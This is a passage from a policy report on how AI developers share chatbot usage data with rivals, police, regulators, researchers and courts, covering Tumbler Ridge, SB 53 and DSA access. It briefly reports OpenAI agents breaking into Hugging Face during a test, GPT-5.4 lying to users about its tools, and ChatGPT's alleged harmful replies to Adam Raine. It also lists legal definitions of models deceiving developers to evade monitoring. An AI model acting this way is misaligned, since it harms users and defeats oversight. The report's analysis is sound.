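Privacy is the most serious objection to wider access, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and relationships and paste in their employers' confidential documents. Nicholas warns that some people might avoid useful help if they feared researchers would see what they wrote. But companies can use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political adverts they saw, citing its privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the agreement did not require this and criticised Facebook for using it as a pretext.

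Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a competitor could use conversations to copy a model. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who trained the chatbot Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, at a cost of roughly $300. This risk is a good reason not to hand over millions of transcripts, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals and short cluster descriptions, which contain none of the model's replies. Totals and descriptions could still reveal which products are popular and what people use them for, which companies may not want rivals to know.

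Cost may be the main obstacle to expanding a programme like Anthropic's. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, though computing was probably a small part of this. At its 2024 estimate of $49 per 100,000 conversations, a study of 250,000 would cost about $120, and even ten times that would be cheap. Staff time is harder to reduce, because lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed each study's design and other staff read through the clusters, including 891 from the Stanford data alone.

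A shared system could save some of this work by reusing questions. Once the companies had approved a question with fixed answers, such as "yes" or "no", they could run it every month without writing or checking new descriptions. Open-ended questions, which are the most likely to reveal a harm that nobody expected, would still need people to read the results.

Companies may also fear embarrassment. A company that let researchers study its conversations could make headlines for harms that were just as common at a competitor that kept its data closed. If every company answered the same questions, the results would show whether one company's problems were unusual. But the Center for Humane Technology acknowledges that its proposal depends on the leading companies wanting to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests that rivals will sometimes accept the same outside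 investigator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that assessment, although it covered the risks from AI agents inside the companies, not what users say to chatbots.

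## What must or do developers share with one another, with authorities and with researchers?

Anthropic chose to run its research pilot and set most of the terms. Developers also share usage data, or findings from it, with competitors, police, regulators and courts. They do some of this by agreement and some because the law requires it, and the public sees little of it.

### Exchange between companies

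The main voluntary channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers three subjects:

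- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons

Members are not obliged to share information after any particular event. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models or improving misuse detection. The Forum says the narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that work on these risks and keep them involved.

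The public learns only in general terms what members of the Frontier Model Forum share with one another. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer, but gives no figures or examples. Outsiders cannot tell whether members report every serious jailbreak to one another or only a few.

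Much of the misuse in threat-intelligence reports falls outside the three subjects. A romance scammer who has a chatbot write love letters is not attacking the model or using a dangerous capability, so companies have to deal with such cases directly. Anthropic dealt directly with the case of a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people chatted with more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps.

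Claude wrote the personas' messages. Models from other providers generated pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make the apps look authentic. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play to Anthropic because the payments and the deception happened elsewhere. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google extra information for their app stores. It also published some of the domains and app names, so the public received part of the information shared with the companies.

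Companies also share information about distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The technique is standard, but developers forbid competitors to use it on their models without permission. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect unauthorized distillation.

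One of Anthropic's cases shows why a single company's records may not be enough. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu wrote a set of hacking challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and then used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The other company's records would have shown someone solving security challenges, while Anthropic's would have shown someone grading the answers.

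Whether this kind of sharing is about safety or business is debatable. Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but the companies also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their products. Sharing the technical signs of a copying campaign serves both aims. The safety argument would not justify sharing customer lists or prices.

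Some of the evidence also contains the private data of people who never chose to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. One customer, who worked for a large Chinese state-owned company, revealed internal code and valid passwords. If Anthropic sent such transcripts to other companies as proof of copying, it would expose these people again. It can avoid this by sharing account details and patterns of requests instead.

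### Child-abuse reports

An American online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must, under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and providers must keep the reported material for a year.

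Companies must report the material once they know about it, but the law does not require them to search for it. A company that scans every uploaded image will therefore file many more reports than one that waits for complaints, even if the two services have the same amount of abuse.

The public sees totals but not individual reports. OpenAI said it made 75,027 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The rise may partly reflect more users, more ways to upload images or better detection, not only more abuse.

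### Tumbler Ridge and threats of violence

American federal law imposes no comparable duty to report threats of violence, so each company decides when to call the police. OpenAI's threshold became public after a mass shooting in Canada.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. About 25 other people were injured.

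OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", the Associated Press reported in 1News' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

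Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* reports that OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI gave the RCMP information about the account only after the shooting. The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged beforehand, and did not mention the attacker. A day later the company asked the province for an RCMP contact.

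The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded her ChatGPT ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

OpenAI announced changes on 26 February. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could report a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would have reported the June account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

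OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national threshold at which AI companies must report a user, which would take the decision away from them.

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months, but they would have needed legal grounds to act against a person who had committed no violence.

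### The privacy case against wider referral

OpenAI says it avoids reporting too many people because an unannounced police visit can distress them, especially if they are young. The law firm Edelson, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, treats this as a poor excuse for a choice that the company's leaders made over some employees' objections. Edelson has an interest in the dispute because it represents Adam Raine's family in their lawsuit against OpenAI. But the privacy argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

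The main argument for it is that real attackers are rare, so most reports would be false alarms, as with misuse classifiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's reviewers find 5,000 alarming accounts in a year and that five of the users will attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police will investigate 4,995 people who would not have attacked anyone. If it reports only the 50 most alarming, and these include two of the five attackers, the police will investigate 48 people needlessly and three attackers will go unreported. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

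Mistaken reports can also do more damage than mistaken bans. A banned user can appeal and get the account back, but a police visit to somebody in a mental-health crisis can put that person in danger, and the report may stay on file. Users might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including users it could have persuaded to seek help. A company with users in almost every country would also have to decide which police forces to trust with reports, because a dissident's angry message about a president could meet the same written threshold as a threat against a school.

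These are strong arguments against reporting everyone whom a classifier flags. They are weaker when trained reviewers have read the conversations and think that someone may be in danger, since the company has already looked at the private material and there are far fewer such cases. The requirement that a threat be "imminent" is also harder to apply to a chatbot log than to a phone call to the police, because people seldom type when they plan to attack, and OpenAI's revised criteria seem to accept this.

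A company could make its threshold for reporting users to the police easier to judge by publishing how many users it reported each year and how many of those reports the police considered credible. These figures would not identify anyone, and they would show whether a looser threshold was helping to find dangerous people or was mostly frightening people who posed no danger.

### What the incident laws require

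Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents. The most detailed American law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much of the same language. The European Union's AI Act has its own definition, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

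| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised totals once a year, from January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Annual reports on AI safety risks from a new state office |
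| AI Act (EU) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No routine publication |

New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline was among the most disputed points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It may matter less than it appears to, because the 72 hours start only when a company has determined that an incident occurred. A company could spend three weeks investigating whether an event qualifies and still report it on time.

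California also has a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. At first sight this could cover a user who threatens a shooting, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and the law defines that term narrowly. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it means one of four things:

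- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk"
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke this

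A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

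The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, developers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other harms.

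### Which incidents fall outside the definitions?

Much of what developers find in usage data would not count as an incident under California's law. The table applies both definitions to cases from earlier sections and from Tumbler Ridge. Some of these cases happened before the laws took effect. The answers are readings of the text, not decisions by a regulator.

| Case | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
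| A banned ChatGPT user later killed eight people | No: the model did none of the three things | Possibly, if ChatGPT contributed to the deaths |
| Adam Raine died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT | No, for the same reason | Possibly, if ChatGPT contributed to the death |
| A Russian group used Claude to attack hotel guests and steal drone technology | Probably not: no known injuries or billion-dollar loss | Possibly, as a serious cyberattack |
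| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Not as loss of control, since nobody was hurt; arguably as deception | Possibly, as a serious cyberattack |
| GPT-5.4 lied to users about its tools in about 0.2% of replies | No: it did not deceive its developer to escape controls | No, unless serious harm followed |

The Hugging Face case is the hardest to classify. A regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI's agents used deception, whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and whether the test was one "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not whether a model would deceive the company.

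Misuse that has not yet caused harm is also outside both definitions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account that used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. The research could help weaken such a virus or make one more dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because of its possible benefits. Governments might well want to know about it, but neither law requires Anthropic to tell them.

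CalMatters (2025) reports other criticisms of SB 53, including that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. The state's first annual summary of the reports is due on 1 January 2027. Because it must be anonymised, it might reveal little more than the number of incidents if companies reported only two or three.

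The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow definitions. It argues that broad ones would make serious cases hard to find among minor reports, and that companies should share near-misses voluntarily instead. It also wants companies to be able to tell a competitor about a problem without automatically having to tell a regulator, since they would otherwise share less. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow rules, but the point about volume is sound. If every lie about tools had to be reported, a service that produced 100 million replies a day and lied at GPT-5.4's rate would have to file more than 200,000 reports daily.

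That is a good reason not to require a report for every false statement, but it doesn't justify telling regulators nothing about them. For common failures, a law could require regular estimates of how often they occur instead of a report on each incident. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but it has no equivalent requirement for harm to ordinary users.

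All the reporting duties also depend on the company noticing the incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the company discovers it, and the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring. OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in a week after the break-in ended, so any deadline would have started only then. A company that keeps no record of a customer's traffic may never discover an incident in that traffic.

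Independent audits could test whether a company's monitoring would catch an incident. Illinois is the first American state to require such audits, and its SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes large frontier developers undergo one every year from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). How useful these audits are will depend on whether auditors can examine the monitoring itself, for example by checking a sample of alerts that staff dismissed, or only the company's written procedures.

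### Can researchers use EU law to get ChatGPT data?

ChatGPT now falls under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives outside researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so researchers cannot yet rely on the right.

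The August decision did not cover Claude or Google's Gemini app. But researchers can already study some AI features inside services that the Commission designated earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40 to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

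Article 40 provides two kinds of access. Paragraph 12 lets researchers, including those outside universities, collect data that is already publicly accessible on the service. They would get little from ChatGPT this way, because most conversations there are private.

Paragraph 4 goes much further because it also covers non-public data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If it approves the project, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

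A regulator, not the company, would choose the researchers, which would remove one weakness of Anthropic's pilot. Each project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to elections, public health, minors and mental well-being, or assess what the company does about them. In principle, researchers could ask for de-identified conversations, classifier scores or totals if their project needed them.

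It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the search engine designation covers, because many conversations involve no web search. The 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function are only part of its total audience. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They also see an argument for including the chat function, because OpenAI has to assess risks from systems "related" to its search service.

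The Commission's reasoning could support a broad reading. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), the German researcher Tobias Mast considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it.

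The difference affects safety researchers' access to data. A researcher studying which news sources ChatGPT cites before an election has a strong claim to the data, but one studying how often it confirms users' delusions would mostly need conversations without a web search, which OpenAI could argue are outside the designation. Regulators or courts will probably have to settle the question when a researcher first requests such conversations.

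### Chat logs in court

Courts can order a company to hand over conversations that it would not give to researchers. The largest known example comes from the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI by the New York Times and other publishers and authors. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

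OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that almost all the others had nothing to do with the case. The judges decided that even conversations without copied articles could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. They thought de-identification, the limited size of the sample and a court order restricting access gave users enough protection.

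De-identification protects users less here than in the studies by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which researchers saw only totals or descriptions. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can read whole conversations, and the details may identify a person even without a name. The users did not agree to this and had no practical way to object. From May to September 2025, an earlier order in the same case also required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

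Safety researchers could learn a lot from these logs. The sample is about 20 times the size of WildChat, and its users did not know that outsiders would read what they wrote. A failure that occurred in three of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 600 times in the sample. But the plaintiffs are allowed to use the logs only for the lawsuit, so the public will see only what the parties quote in open court.

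The Raine family's lawsuit made far fewer conversations public but showed much more about one person, including alleged safety scores, which outsiders can rarely compare with what happened to a user. Adam Raine's parents found months of his conversations with ChatGPT after his death and quoted from them in the complaint they filed in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

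The family chose the excerpts to support its case. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the quoted passages lacked context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The family's and OpenAI's accounts could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies.
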